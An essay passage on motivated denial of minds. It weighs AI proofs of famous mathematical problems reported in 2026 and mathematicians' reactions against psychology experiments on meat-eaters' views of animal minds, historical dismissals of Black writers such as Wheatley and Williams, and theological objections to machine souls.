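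### Fermat's last theorem

Armer described a critic who fails the second check. At a meeting in England around 1960, the critic said that machines would have to prove Fermat's last theorem before anyone could say that they think. Nobody had yet proved the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Armer replied that by the critic's logic no human being had yet thought either.

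The demand would have been reasonable as a sufficient test. A machine that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1960 would have done something remarkable, but failing to prove it would have shown very little. The critic made the proof a necessary condition, which no one at the meeting met. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, after years of working mostly alone, and only he and perhaps a few others would meet the condition now.

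A machine that proved the theorem today could be drawing on Wiles's proof, so a fair test should use a problem that people have not solved. AI systems have now solved several. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, mention an Erdős conjecture that AI disproved in May 2026 after it had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down.

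On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results. One of them was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then an unproved conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the result with several checkers the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that day.

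Alpöge did more than press a button, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). By the standard of the critic in Armer's story, it would be very hard to deny that machines can think.

A critic may ask whether these systems, like Deep Blue, have won by a kind of specialised search. For the October results, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. That is too little computing for the teams of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which a program might find by trying a great many cases. The rest were mostly proofs of general statements. Language models can also do many things besides mathematics, so critics cannot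 dismiss them as narrow, as they could Deep Blue.

Mathematics resembles chess in one important way, since a program such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct. Developers can therefore reward a model automatically for correct work. If models trained like this were brilliant wherever a computer can check the answer and poor everywhere else, a person could reasonably lower her estimate of their general intelligence, as she did after learning about Deep Blue. The weak performance of AI systems at judging research proposals is slight evidence of this pattern. But the German Mathematical Society, defending the work of human mathematicians in a statement of November 2026, said that mathematics, unlike chess, is not a closed system that training can exhaust. If the society is right, success in mathematics is better evidence of general intelligence than success in chess was.

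### How mathematicians describe the work

In February 2026, before most of these results, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer wrote that he had not seen a language model come up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". The blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted him and agreed, but its author admitted that he could no longer say, as he would have a few months earlier, that AI had yet to prove a new theorem. The blogger raised his estimate of AI rather than deciding that proving theorems had been easy all along.

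Whether machines have since met Hairer's standard depends on the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Experts who worked through it found no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, so a sceptic could argue that the problem demanded less originality than they thought.

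But few people would pass a test that counted only new concepts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thinks could hardly be more different used one of his own tricks, and he called those solutions "deeply creative". In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who had produced one of the October proofs would receive "an instant Fields Medal".

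Another of the October proofs may have met even Hairer's standard. It settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written and full of irrelevant citations. She also said it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information), which she called "alien craziness".

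De Toffoli and Duede propose a different requirement, that proofs be intelligible and shareable, so that mathematicians can grasp why a theorem is true and pass the idea on. The Riemann proof does not meet this requirement yet. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge put the written version at over 250,000 pages, then said this was a joke and the length was 60,000.

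This is better explained by a choice that mathematicians rarely had to make before than by a standard that rose because machines had met the old one. Until recently it was practically impossible to turn a complicated proof into code that a computer could check, so nearly every proof that mathematicians accepted was also one that some of them understood. Now that a computer can verify a proof nobody understands, mathematicians have had to decide whether they value verifying a proof or understanding it. Some had already decided in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem and critics complained that nobody could check the whole argument by hand.

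The requirement may also exclude some human work. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups fills thousands of pages in hundreds of articles, and hardly anyone has mastered all of it. More importantly, it is a requirement for good mathematics rather than for intelligence. A machine that finds a correct proof nobody can follow may have contributed little to human knowledge, but it has still solved the problem.

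Buckmaster makes a similar distinction. In the same week that he announced his own result with Alpöge, he told a panel that "for math to be important, it has to have human understanding" (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*).

Tarik Aougab goes further in *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) and writes that "mathematics is by definition a human practice". Like the dictionary definition that a debater once quoted against Turing, this one settles the question before anyone looks at what a machine has done. Aougab uses it to argue that universities should keep giving people the chance to do mathematics. A person can accept both the definition and the argument and still think the machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis is intelligent.

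Other mathematicians have changed what they expect of people. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, state that language models "gained the ability to do mathematical research" in 2026. They propose that departments rely less on published papers when hiring, and more on the understanding and judgement that candidates show in talks, discussions and oral examinations. Nicholas Williams, on Proofs and Prompts, finds it sad that solving problems no longer sets mathematicians apart, and points out that they also have to work out which conjectures are worth making. Both responses base human worth on something other than the ability that machines now have, but neither denies that machines have it.

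### Those with the most to lose

If people deny machine intelligence out of pride and self-interest, mathematicians should now be among the most stubborn deniers, because many have built their careers on solving problems that machines have started to solve. Moshkovitz had a clear motive for denial, since a machine had just beaten her to what her husband calls a central career aspiration. She complained about the machine's writing, but she also said that "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

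Younger mathematicians may have even more at stake, because they don't have permanent jobs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 of them, mostly graduate students, at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). Nearly all answered before OpenAI released its 372 results. The table gives some of the percentages that Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

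| Question | More negative answer | More positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has your chance of staying in academic mathematics changed over the last couple of months? | Fallen: about 70 | Risen: 9 |
| Will AI make it harder or easier for you to get a permanent post? | Harder: 76 | Easier: 7 |
| Has AI changed your motivation to do research? | Less motivated: 77 | More motivated: 10 |
| Do you like using AI for research? | Dislike: 55 | Like: 31 |

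Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people said "very unhappy" and six said "very happy". Turing expected such feelings to make people put their heads in the sand, but most of the respondents seem to be facing the threat. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, adds that more than 60 per cent paid for AI subscriptions themselves. About 17 per cent spent 200 dollars a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, many of them for fear of falling behind. People who spend that much of a student's income on a tool they dislike presumably believe that it works.

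But the survey didn't ask whether AI is intelligent, and a person can fear for her job without thinking it is. One respondent pointed out that a university could pay a postdoctoral researcher $40,000 a year or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI computing. An administrator might choose the computing even if it did worse work. The survey also began as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, so it may have attracted people who were already worried.

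DeepTech describes a disagreement that is more directly relevant to the prediction. Some mathematicians with permanent posts have suggested that machines could prove theorems while people explain the results and write them up for others. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave mathematics if only that work remained, and one objection was that AI would soon be able to do it too. Here the people with less secure jobs rate the machines' abilities more highly than those with secure jobs do. Motivated denial predicts the opposite, although professors may also have their own reasons to believe there will always be work for mathematicians.

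Even the angriest critics seldom deny what the machines can do. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that twenty-five Fields medalists signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics. According to DeepTech, the signatories warned companies against treating unsolved problems as mere benchmarks, a complaint that would make little sense if the systems couldn't solve them. Henry Wilton, writing on Proofs and Prompts, accuses OpenAI of being ready to destroy the structures of the mathematical community for profit. He also considers it unjust that its models "learned to reason by copying the very reasoning" that mathematicians had made freely available. His complaint grants that the models reason, which many philosophers who have no quarrel with OpenAI would not.

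The best evidence of the AI effect among mathematicians comes from the group theorist Xiaolei Wu. On the day of the October release, Wu saw people claiming that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important after all. According to Aaronson, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs by the following day, so these people could not have learned from them that the problems were easy. But Wu doesn't say how many people made this claim, or whether they had thought the problems important before. Their earlier papers might show whether they had, because mathematicians usually explain in an introduction why a problem is worth solving.

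## Whether people deny the minds of animals and other humans when it pays them

None of the experiments on machines varied only what a person stands to lose by admitting that a machine is intelligent. Psychologists have come closer to doing this with farm animals. Eating an animal gives people a motive to see its mind as limited, and an experimenter can serve some people meat and others fruit while telling everyone the same things about the animal.

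Most people like animals and also eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. They use cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, to explain how people live with it. Bratanova and Loughnan (2011) note that people can end the discomfort by changing what they do or what they think. For example, someone who wants to keep eating pork can decide that pigs don't suffer much.

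### Beef, lamb and apples

In an early test, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave people dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asked them about a cow (*The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, 2010). Those who ate beef gave the cow a lower moral status and felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general. Eating beef lowered their estimate of the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly, through a statistical link with other answers, so the experiment is better evidence about moral concern than about minds.

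Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) asked Australian students about minds directly in the three studies of *Don't Mind Meat?*. In the first, 63 meat-eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities. The more mind they saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42). Appetite may distort people's judgement, but they could also refuse to eat some animals, such as dolphins, because they think them clever. The ratings may also reflect real differences, since prawns probably do have simpler minds than dolphins.

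The second study showed 66 meat-eaters a cow and a sheep, both standing in grass. They read that the first animal would spend its time grazing and that the second would go to an abattoir and end up in a supermarket. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 on average and those of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.08. The grazing animal always came first, so people might have given lower ratings the second time for some other reason, such as boredom. But 57 vegetarians rated the two animals almost identically (5.06 and 5.07), which makes boredom a less likely explanation.

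The third study is the most convincing. The students rated either a cow or a sheep, and were later asked to take part in a food-tasting study in which they might have to eat meat. Eight refused, leaving 120. Everyone who remained wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, within sight of a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat. Half expected to taste the meat and half expected to taste an apple. While the experimenter fetched plates, all of them rated the animal whose meat was on the table.

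The average rating hardly changed between the first animal and the second among students expecting an apple (4.40 and 4.38), but it fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat. Both groups had thought about slaughter and been willing to eat meat, so the most likely cause of the difference is the food they expected to eat. Students whose ratings fell most also reported slightly fewer unpleasant feelings, as the theory predicts.

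The fall was small, though, at 0.28 on a seven-point scale. It was also an average across 18 capacities, ranging from reasoning and planning to hunger and hearing, so it doesn't show whether the students thought the animal less intelligent, less able to feel or a little of both.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

Tyler Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, after publicly committing to a method and a standard of success. Both findings held up. The correlation between the mind people attributed to an animal and their willingness to eat it was −0.45. Ratings of mind fell from 4.81 for the grazing animal to 4.66 for the one going to slaughter, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the original. Participants still rated the grazing animal first,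 and the team did not repeat the study with the roast meat.

Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, varied the order in the first of two experiments and found no sign that it mattered. They also showed a picture of the animal being processed for meat, but the effect was still smaller, at 0.15 standard deviations among 311 people. In the second experiment, the picture of slaughter had a similar effect (0.16), but a caption about slaughter under a picture of an animal in a field had no reliable effect (0.04). Those participants rated cows or pigs in general, and people may find it easier to attribute less mind to one cow bound for slaughter than to all cows.

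If self-interest drives the denial, people who are most attached to meat should deny animals' minds the most. Tan and colleagues found this in their second experiment but not in their first. Other studies have also given mixed results. Jacobs and colleagues mention a study by Possidónio and others that used a different selection of animals and found no link between how edible an animal seems and how well people believe it can think or feel.

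De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when researchers labelled the animals as food. Someone with no plans to eat kangaroo has little to feel guilty about, so part of the effect may come from the category itself rather than from a wish to avoid guilt.

Nobody knows the correct rating for a cow's mind, which is a problem for all these studies and for research on machines. Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Are We Smart Enough to Remember How Smart Animals Are?*, avoided it by testing memory, where answers are right or wrong. In nine experiments with 3,162 people, participants read statements about an animal. Half suggested that it had a mind (it can fish food out of a narrow hole with a stick) and half that it lacked one (it cannot recognise itself in a mirror). When tested soon afterwards, meat-eaters remembered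 more of the statements for a mind than against one if the animal was a dog, but not if it was a pig. Vegetarians and vegans remembered more of the statements for a mind with both animals.

This is good evidence of a double standard, but the meat-eaters' bias was in what they remembered about dogs. They remembered the evidence for and against a mind in pigs about equally well. After a week, both meat-eaters and vegetarians showed signs of shifting towards the statements that suggested no mind, and a taste for pork can't explain the shift in vegetarians.

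### Clever pigs

A person who wants to keep eating pork can accept that pigs are intelligent and decide that it doesn't matter. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, first checked that intelligence normally matters to people. They asked 59 Americans to imagine scientists on another planet who were considering whether to hunt an animal called the trablan. When trablans were described as using tools and solving problems, 94 per cent voted against hunting them, compared with 61 per cent when they were described as unable to do either.

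In the second study, 143 British pork eaters each read about pigs, trablans or tapirs, which people eat in parts of Asia and South America. The descriptions differed only in the animal's name and in whether they presented it as more intelligent or less intelligent than a dog. The table gives the average moral standing that participants granted the animal, from 0 to 100, based on questions such as how guilty they would feel about eating it.

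| Animal | Described as clever | Described as dull | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 53 | 44 | 9 |
| Tapir | 78 | 62 | 16 |
| Trablan | 77 | 54 | 23 |

People who read that pigs were clever believed it, rating them about as intelligent as the other two animals (5.55 out of 7, against 5.62 for tapirs and 5.44 for trablans), yet they gave pigs much less moral standing. Piazza and Loughnan conclude that intelligence made no difference for pigs, because the nine-point gap could be due to chance. But when they compared the gaps for the three animals directly, the differences could also be due to chance, so this study doesn't establish that intelligence counts for less in an animal people eat.

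The third study supports the claim better. Among 117 people, those who learned that pigs were clever gave them a moral standing of 43, compared with 33 among those who learned that they were dull. Others answered as they thought a bacon-lover called John would, and their figures were 60 and 29. This time the difference between the two gaps was statistically reliable. People seem to expect that learning pigs are clever would trouble someone else more than it troubles them. However, John also owned a dog, and a dog owner might well be especially moved to hear that pigs are cleverer than dogs.

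The ratings in the second study matter most for the question of whether people recognise intelligence. The participants had a reason to deny that pigs are clever, but they didn't deny it. They may have been repeating what they had just read, but accepting the description was evidently easy, since they could do so and still eat pork. Avoiding such information would be even easier. In an unpublished study that Piazza and Loughnan mention, people more committed to eating meat were less interested in reading about the minds of pigs (a correlation of −0.28), but no less interested in reading about the minds of dogs.

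### Tools and language

Most people don't eat chimpanzees, so their reason for denying that chimpanzees are clever would be pride. In 1960 Jane Goodall, who was 26 and had no degree, watched a chimpanzee she had named David Greybeard push a piece of grass into a termite mound in Tanzania and pull it out covered with insects. Washington State University's *Jane Goodall* quotes her as recalling that he also stripped the leaves off a twig to fish with, so he was making a tool, not just using one. According to the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a Woman Changed the Definition of Man*, she had learned at school that the best definition of a human being was "man the tool-maker".

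Louis Leakey, the palaeontologist who had sent her, replied: "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans." (This is the wording in the Jane Goodall Institute's *Leakey and Goodall*, and other versions differ slightly.) Scientists kept the word "tool" and gave up the definition of man. A definition meant to pick out human beings has to change if it also picks out chimpanzees, and one can change it while accepting what Goodall saw and admitting that chimpanzees are cleverer than anyone thought. It would have been much more suspicious if scientists had insisted that a stripped twig isn't really a tool.

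Language then became the main dividing line. In 1966 the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a young chimpanzee called Washoe in Nevada and using American Sign Language with her. She learned about 130 signs. When a researcher pointed to a swan and asked what it was, she signed "water" and "bird". Some people took this as a new compound word, but she may have been naming two things she could see.

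Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to settle whether a chimpanzee could produce sentences by teaching signs to one he named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned 125 signs, and his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of them. Terrace at first thought these were sentences, but videotapes showed that Nim was often repeating what his teacher had just signed, and that only about 12 per cent of his signing was spontaneous. A child's sentences grow longer with age, but Nim's utterances stayed at an average of fewer than two signs. His longest, a request for an orange, had sixteen signs but only five different ones.

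Terrace published these conclusions in *Science* in 1979, in "Can an Ape Create a Sentence?", and extended the criticism to films of Washoe. He is hard to accuse of motivated denial, because he had spent years on the project and would have been far more famous if Nim had talked. He may still have been too pessimistic about apes. Dozens of teachers had drilled Nim, often in a small bare room, and later observers found that he signed spontaneously much more often when people chatted with him. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols on a keyboard, later carried out 72 per cent of 660 spoken requests correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl.

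*Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) is a more recent study of how wild bonobos combine their calls. In a trivial combination, the meanings add up, as a Danish doctor is both Danish and a doctor. In a nontrivial one, one part changes the meaning of the other, so a bad doctor need not be a bad person who practises medicine. Earlier studies had suggested that only humans make nontrivial combinations. The researchers recorded what was happening whenever a bonobo called, used this to estimate what each call meant, and then compared the combinations with their parts. Three of the four kinds of combination they identified were nontrivial.

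Thom Scott-Phillips, a cognitive scientist, objects in Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* that even signalling between bacteria might meet most of the study's criteria. He also says that a study applying the same method to bacteria and finding nothing would count against him, which suggests he isn't just trying to protect human uniqueness. Townsend accepts that the ability may be more widespread than people assumed, but doubts that it goes far beyond primates. He and Surbeck suggest in the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* that humans and bonobos inherited it from a common ancestor at least seven million years ago. It could also have evolved separately in each.

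In January 2026 Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg reported in *Current Biology* that a cow can use tools. Veronika, a pet on an Austrian farm, picked up a deck brush with her tongue, gripped it in her mouth and scratched herself with it. She usually used the bristles on her back and the smooth end of the handle on softer parts such as her udder. People have kept cattle for about ten thousand years, but this was the first scientific report of tool use in cattle. Perhaps people who eat cows rarely look for signs of intelligence in them. But most cattle also die young and have no brushes, so there may have been little tool use to see.

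### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

How much mind to credit Veronika with depends partly on a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894: one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it. Morgan had watched his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony first lifted it by accident, while pushing his head between the railings to look at the road, and only gradually came to put his head in the right place. A visitor who saw only the result might have thought that he understood latches. Nobody recorded how Veronika learned to use the brush, and she might similarly have found out by trial and error which end felt better on which part of her body.

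A few years later, the case of Clever Hans showed why the canon was useful. Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number of taps. His owner, a retired schoolteacher, had sincerely believed that Hans could do arithmetic.

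Frans de Waal, a primatologist, thought that scientists had become so afraid of anthropomorphism that they often made the opposite mistake, which he named "anthropodenial" in 1997. He meant a refusal, before looking at the evidence, to see humanlike traits in animals or animal-like traits in ourselves. He also argued that there is another way to keep explanations simple besides Morgan's canon. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes cause the behaviour, because otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour twice by different means. On this view, someone who says that a chimpanzee consoling a beaten companion feels nothing like sympathy needs to justify that claim.

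De Waal's rule can also mislead. A chimpanzee's broad grin on a greetings card looks happy to us, but it usually signals fear or submission. Morgan added in a later edition that his canon doesn't rule out a higher mental process when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. So the two men disagreed less about evidence than about what to assume before there is any. De Waal's assumption is reasonable for a chimpanzee but weaker for a cow, because it depends on how recently the animal shared an ancestor with humans.

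### Phillis Wheatley and Francis Williams

People have also denied the minds of other people. Europeans argued about the souls of Native Americans in the sixteenth century, and two centuries later people doubted the talent of the poet Phillis Wheatley. Slave traders took her from West Africa to Boston in 1761, when she was about seven, and the Wheatley family bought her and taught her to read. She was soon reading the Bible, English poetry and some Latin, and she published her first poem in her early teens.

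By 1772 she had enough poems for a book but couldn't find enough subscribers in Boston to pay for it. Her London publisher heard that many readers would doubt she had written the poems, so *Poems on Various Subjects, Religious and Moral* appeared in 1773 with a statement by eighteen prominent Boston men, including the governor of Massachusetts and the merchant John Hancock. They said they believed the poems were hers, and that some of the best judges had examined her and thought her "qualified to write them". Historians disagree about whether a formal examination ever took place. Several of the signatories owned slaves, but their interest in slavery didn't stop them from recognising her ability.

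Thomas Jefferson, the future American president, dismissed Phillis Wheatley's poetry in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in the 1780s. He called the poems "published under her name" beneath "the dignity of criticism". He claimed that he had never found a black person who had uttered a thought above plain narration, and he suspected that black people were naturally inferior to whites in reason and imagination. He gave a reason that others could check, arguing that Roman slaves had lived in worse conditions and some had still become great writers. But Romans often employed slaves as tutors to their children, as he admitted himself, while most American slave owners gave their slaves no comparable education.

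The philosopher David Hume had written something similar in a footnote of 1753. He suspected that black people were naturally inferior, and he dismissed reports of a learned black man in Jamaica. Hume thought the man was probably admired for slender accomplishments, "like a parrot, who speaks a few words plainly". He was referring to Francis Williams, a free Jamaican who wrote Latin verse and whom Hume had never met. A portrait shows Williams in his study with books and globes. In 2024 the historian Fara Dabhoiwala argued that the open book in front of him is Newton's *Principia*, at the pages on calculating the path of a comet, and that the sky outside the window shows Halley's comet, which returned in 1759 as Newton's theory had predicted.

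Slavery gave many people a reason to want such judgements to be true. In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu had described this motive in a satire of slavery's defenders. His imaginary speaker says that we cannot suppose these people are human because, if we did, "a suspicion would follow that we ourselves are not Christians". Edward Long, a Jamaican planter, came close to fitting the satire. In his *History of Jamaica* (1774) he quoted Hume with approval and printed one of Williams's Latin poems to find fault with it. He insisted on judging the poem as the work of a man with a university education, and so credited its merits to the teaching while blaming the poet for its faults.

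Thomas Jefferson's motives are harder to judge. He owned more than 600 people over his life and lived on their work. Yet in the *Notes* he condemned slavery, and he used the supposed inferiority of black people to argue that they should leave the country once freed. Hume is not known to have owned any slaves. Someone can pick up a prejudice that serves other people's interests without gaining much from it himself.

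Thomas Jefferson's response to new evidence is the clearest sign that he was protecting a conclusion. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free black astronomer from Maryland, sent him the calculations for an almanac. Jefferson replied politely that nobody wished more than he did to see such proofs. But in 1809 he told a friend he suspected that a white neighbour had helped Banneker, whose mind he now called "very common". Most white Americans would also have failed Jefferson's standard, since few of them wrote good poetry or calculated eclipses.

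Many people disagreed at the time. The Scottish philosopher James Beattie replied to Hume in 1770 that an ancient Greek could have said the same of the Britons, who were then illiterate, and that nobody should expect works of genius from people whose masters forbid them to do anything but obey. Thomas Clarkson, a leading English campaigner against the slave trade, quoted Wheatley's poems in 1786 and wrote that if she was meant for slavery, most of the inhabitants of Britain would lose their claim to freedom. Clarkson had a cause to serve too, but readers could judge the poems he quoted for themselves.

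In a speech of 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out that southern states had laws against teaching slaves to read and write. He said he would argue about whether a slave was a man when someone could show him such laws about animals. The people who passed these laws knew that slaves could learn. Slave owners also bought and sold people for their skill as carpenters and blacksmiths. Lawmakers and owners therefore recognised slaves' intelligence in practice, though many of them denied it.

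### What carries over to machines

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may deny the minds of humanlike robots for the same reason they deny the minds of animals they eat, and their experiment with the radioactive mines fits this explanation. The clearest lesson for AI is that self-interest can lower people's estimate of another being's mind. The experiments on meat suggest that this effect is usually small, but the history of slavery shows that a society can rely on such a denial for centuries.

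They also help predict which denials will be tempting. A meat-eater gains most by doubting that pigs suffer, and can accept that they are clever. People who use AI systems are in a similar position. If a machine could suffer, its owner might have to stop running it all night, or might not be free to delete it, but she is paying for its intelligence. A translator whose job is at risk, however, has a reason to deny that intelligence, as a slave owner had a reason to deny that the people he owned were his equals.

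The ways people dismiss evidence of machine intelligence are also old. The phrase "stochastic parrot" recalls Hume's parrot, and the claim that a machine's intelligence belongs to its makers resembles the suspicion that someone else wrote Wheatley's poems. But a similar claim can be false of one being and true of another. Wheatley learned to write poetry by reading Alexander Pope, as white poets of her day did. Her critics knew that she was a human being with a brain like theirs, who had grown up learning from other people as they had. They didn't have the very good reason they needed, given this knowledge, to think that her verses came from anything other than talent.

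De Waal's argument doesn't support the idea that a language model thinks or feels as we do, because a model has no body like ours and shares no recent ancestor with us. Morgan's canon helps only a little, because nobody has ranked the processes inside a language model from lower to higher, as Morgan did for animals.

Training on human writing weakens the comparison further for feelings. A dog doesn't learn to yelp from descriptions of pain, but a language model was trained on millions of them and can produce a convincing one whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, because the system can pass a test for feeling by imitating the people the test was based on. Intelligence is harder to fake, since a correct proof or a good choice of tool is just as good when it comes from a machine.

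Past mistakes don't settle the present question either. We remember Hume's remark about Williams because it was wrong and did harm. But people have also been right to deny minds, or at least particular abilities, as Pfungst was about the horse's arithmetic and Weizenbaum about ELIZA's understanding. Someone who says that a chatbot doesn't understand what it is told may turn out to be wrong, as Thomas Jefferson was, or right, as Pfungst was. Finding out requires testing the chatbot, as Pfungst tested the horse, in conditions where it would respond differently depending on whether it understood.

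## Whether religious belief stands in the way

Pfungst could test whether the horse Clever Hans did arithmetic because everyone agreed on what counted as doing arithmetic. Someone who believes that thinking is done by an immortal soul may doubt that any test could reveal thought in a machine, since no experiment detects souls. This was the first objection Turing answered in his 1950 paper, and he found it unconvincing.

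### The soul and God's power

The theological objection is that no animal or machine can think, because thinking belongs to the soul and God has given souls only to humans. This reasoning supports only the weaker conclusion that no animal or machine does think, because it leaves open whether God could give one a soul.

Turing argued that God could give a soul to an animal or a machine. Believers admit that God can't make one equal to two, he wrote, but surely God is free to give a soul to an elephant. God might do so only if a mutation also gave the elephant a brain good enough to serve the soul's needs, and Turing thought the same could hold for machines. Engineers who built a suitable machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. In both cases, he wrote, people would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

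Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, defends the objection and concludes that Turing's reply fails. The reply does have a gap, because even if God could give a machine a soul, it doesn't follow that he has or ever will. A believer can accept that God is all-powerful and still hold that he gives souls only to human beings.

A believer who says that God would not give a computer a soul needs some reason to think she knows his intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* remarks that there is little evidence that God opposes giving souls to computers. The Bible teaches that God made human beings in his image, but not that he would refuse a mind to anything they built. The believer can still claim that God has chosen not to give machines souls, but this doesn't prove that thinking machines are impossible.

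If God decides what receives a soul, an engineer who builds the right body still can't be sure that a thinker will occupy it. Parents are in the same position, but people call children clever without first requiring proof that they have souls.

Turing added that people had once quoted the Psalms and the Book of Joshua to show that the Earth stands still. The comparison is fair only if evidence can also contradict the theological objection, and it can contradict one form of it. If proving a hard new theorem requires thought, and thought requires a soul, then machines without souls should be unable to prove one. Now that machines have proved several, a believer can decide that proving theorems doesn't require thought, that thought doesn't require a soul, or that the machines have souls. The first answer is probably the most tempting, but a believer who chooses it can no longer use mathematics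 to show what the soul can do, as philosophers since Plato have done.

### Aliens and laboratory embryos

The philosopher Cutter, in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, takes the third answer seriously. He assumes that human beings have souls and that engineers will one day build a machine that can do almost any task as well as a typical person and whose internal organisation resembles a brain's, at least in the abstract. He argues that we should then put the probability that the machine has a soul above about one in four.

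In his main argument, he compares the machine with imagined aliens made of green goo, who have languages, governments and art, and whose nervous systems process information roughly as ours do. Most people who believe in souls would not rule out that these aliens had them. Anyone who accepts this but rules out a soul for the machine has to name something that humans and aliens share and the machine lacks. It can't be the material, because humans aren't made of goo, and it can't be behaviour or organisation, because the machine has those too.

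A critic might say that people made the machine, whereas the aliens evolved. In reply, Cutter imagines scientists assembling a human embryo molecule by molecule, which then grows into a baby. Few believers would deny the baby a soul because of how it began, so it is hard to see why the machine's origin should matter.

A better reply for the critic is that a soul is what makes a living thing alive, a view that goes back to Aristotle. Cutter answers that future machines may copy themselves, take in energy and keep their internal conditions steady, and that we have no strong reason to think only living things can have the kind of soul that underlies thought. This shows that the critic shouldn't be certain. But Aristotle's view is about two thousand years older than computers, so nobody devised it to exclude them, and a person who already holds it has a principled reason to doubt that a machine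 has a soul. Cutter himself thinks nobody should be more than moderately confident that machines will have souls.

Even if he is right, souls may have little to do with whether a machine is intelligent. Cutter allows that a computer might affect a soul without the soul affecting the computer. Such a soul might have feelings, but the machine's work would have a complete physical explanation without it. The accountant's tax plan would be just as good without the soul. A soul matters much more to whether the machine is conscious and whether anyone could wrong it.

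Several Christian writers agree that their faith doesn't settle the question. Bjork, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul*, argues that Christian theology doesn't depend on there being a limit to what AI can achieve. Hoskins (2016), in *Digital Souls*, holds that Christians may disagree about conscious machines, depending on what they take the soul to be. The blog post *Religious People Shouldn't Deny AI Consciousness* responds to believers who argued that AI can't be conscious because God gives souls only to humans. It points out that the philosopher David Chalmers denies that consciousness is physical and still takes the possibility of conscious machines seriously. These writers are arguing against a view they expect other believers to hold, which is some evidence that the view is common.

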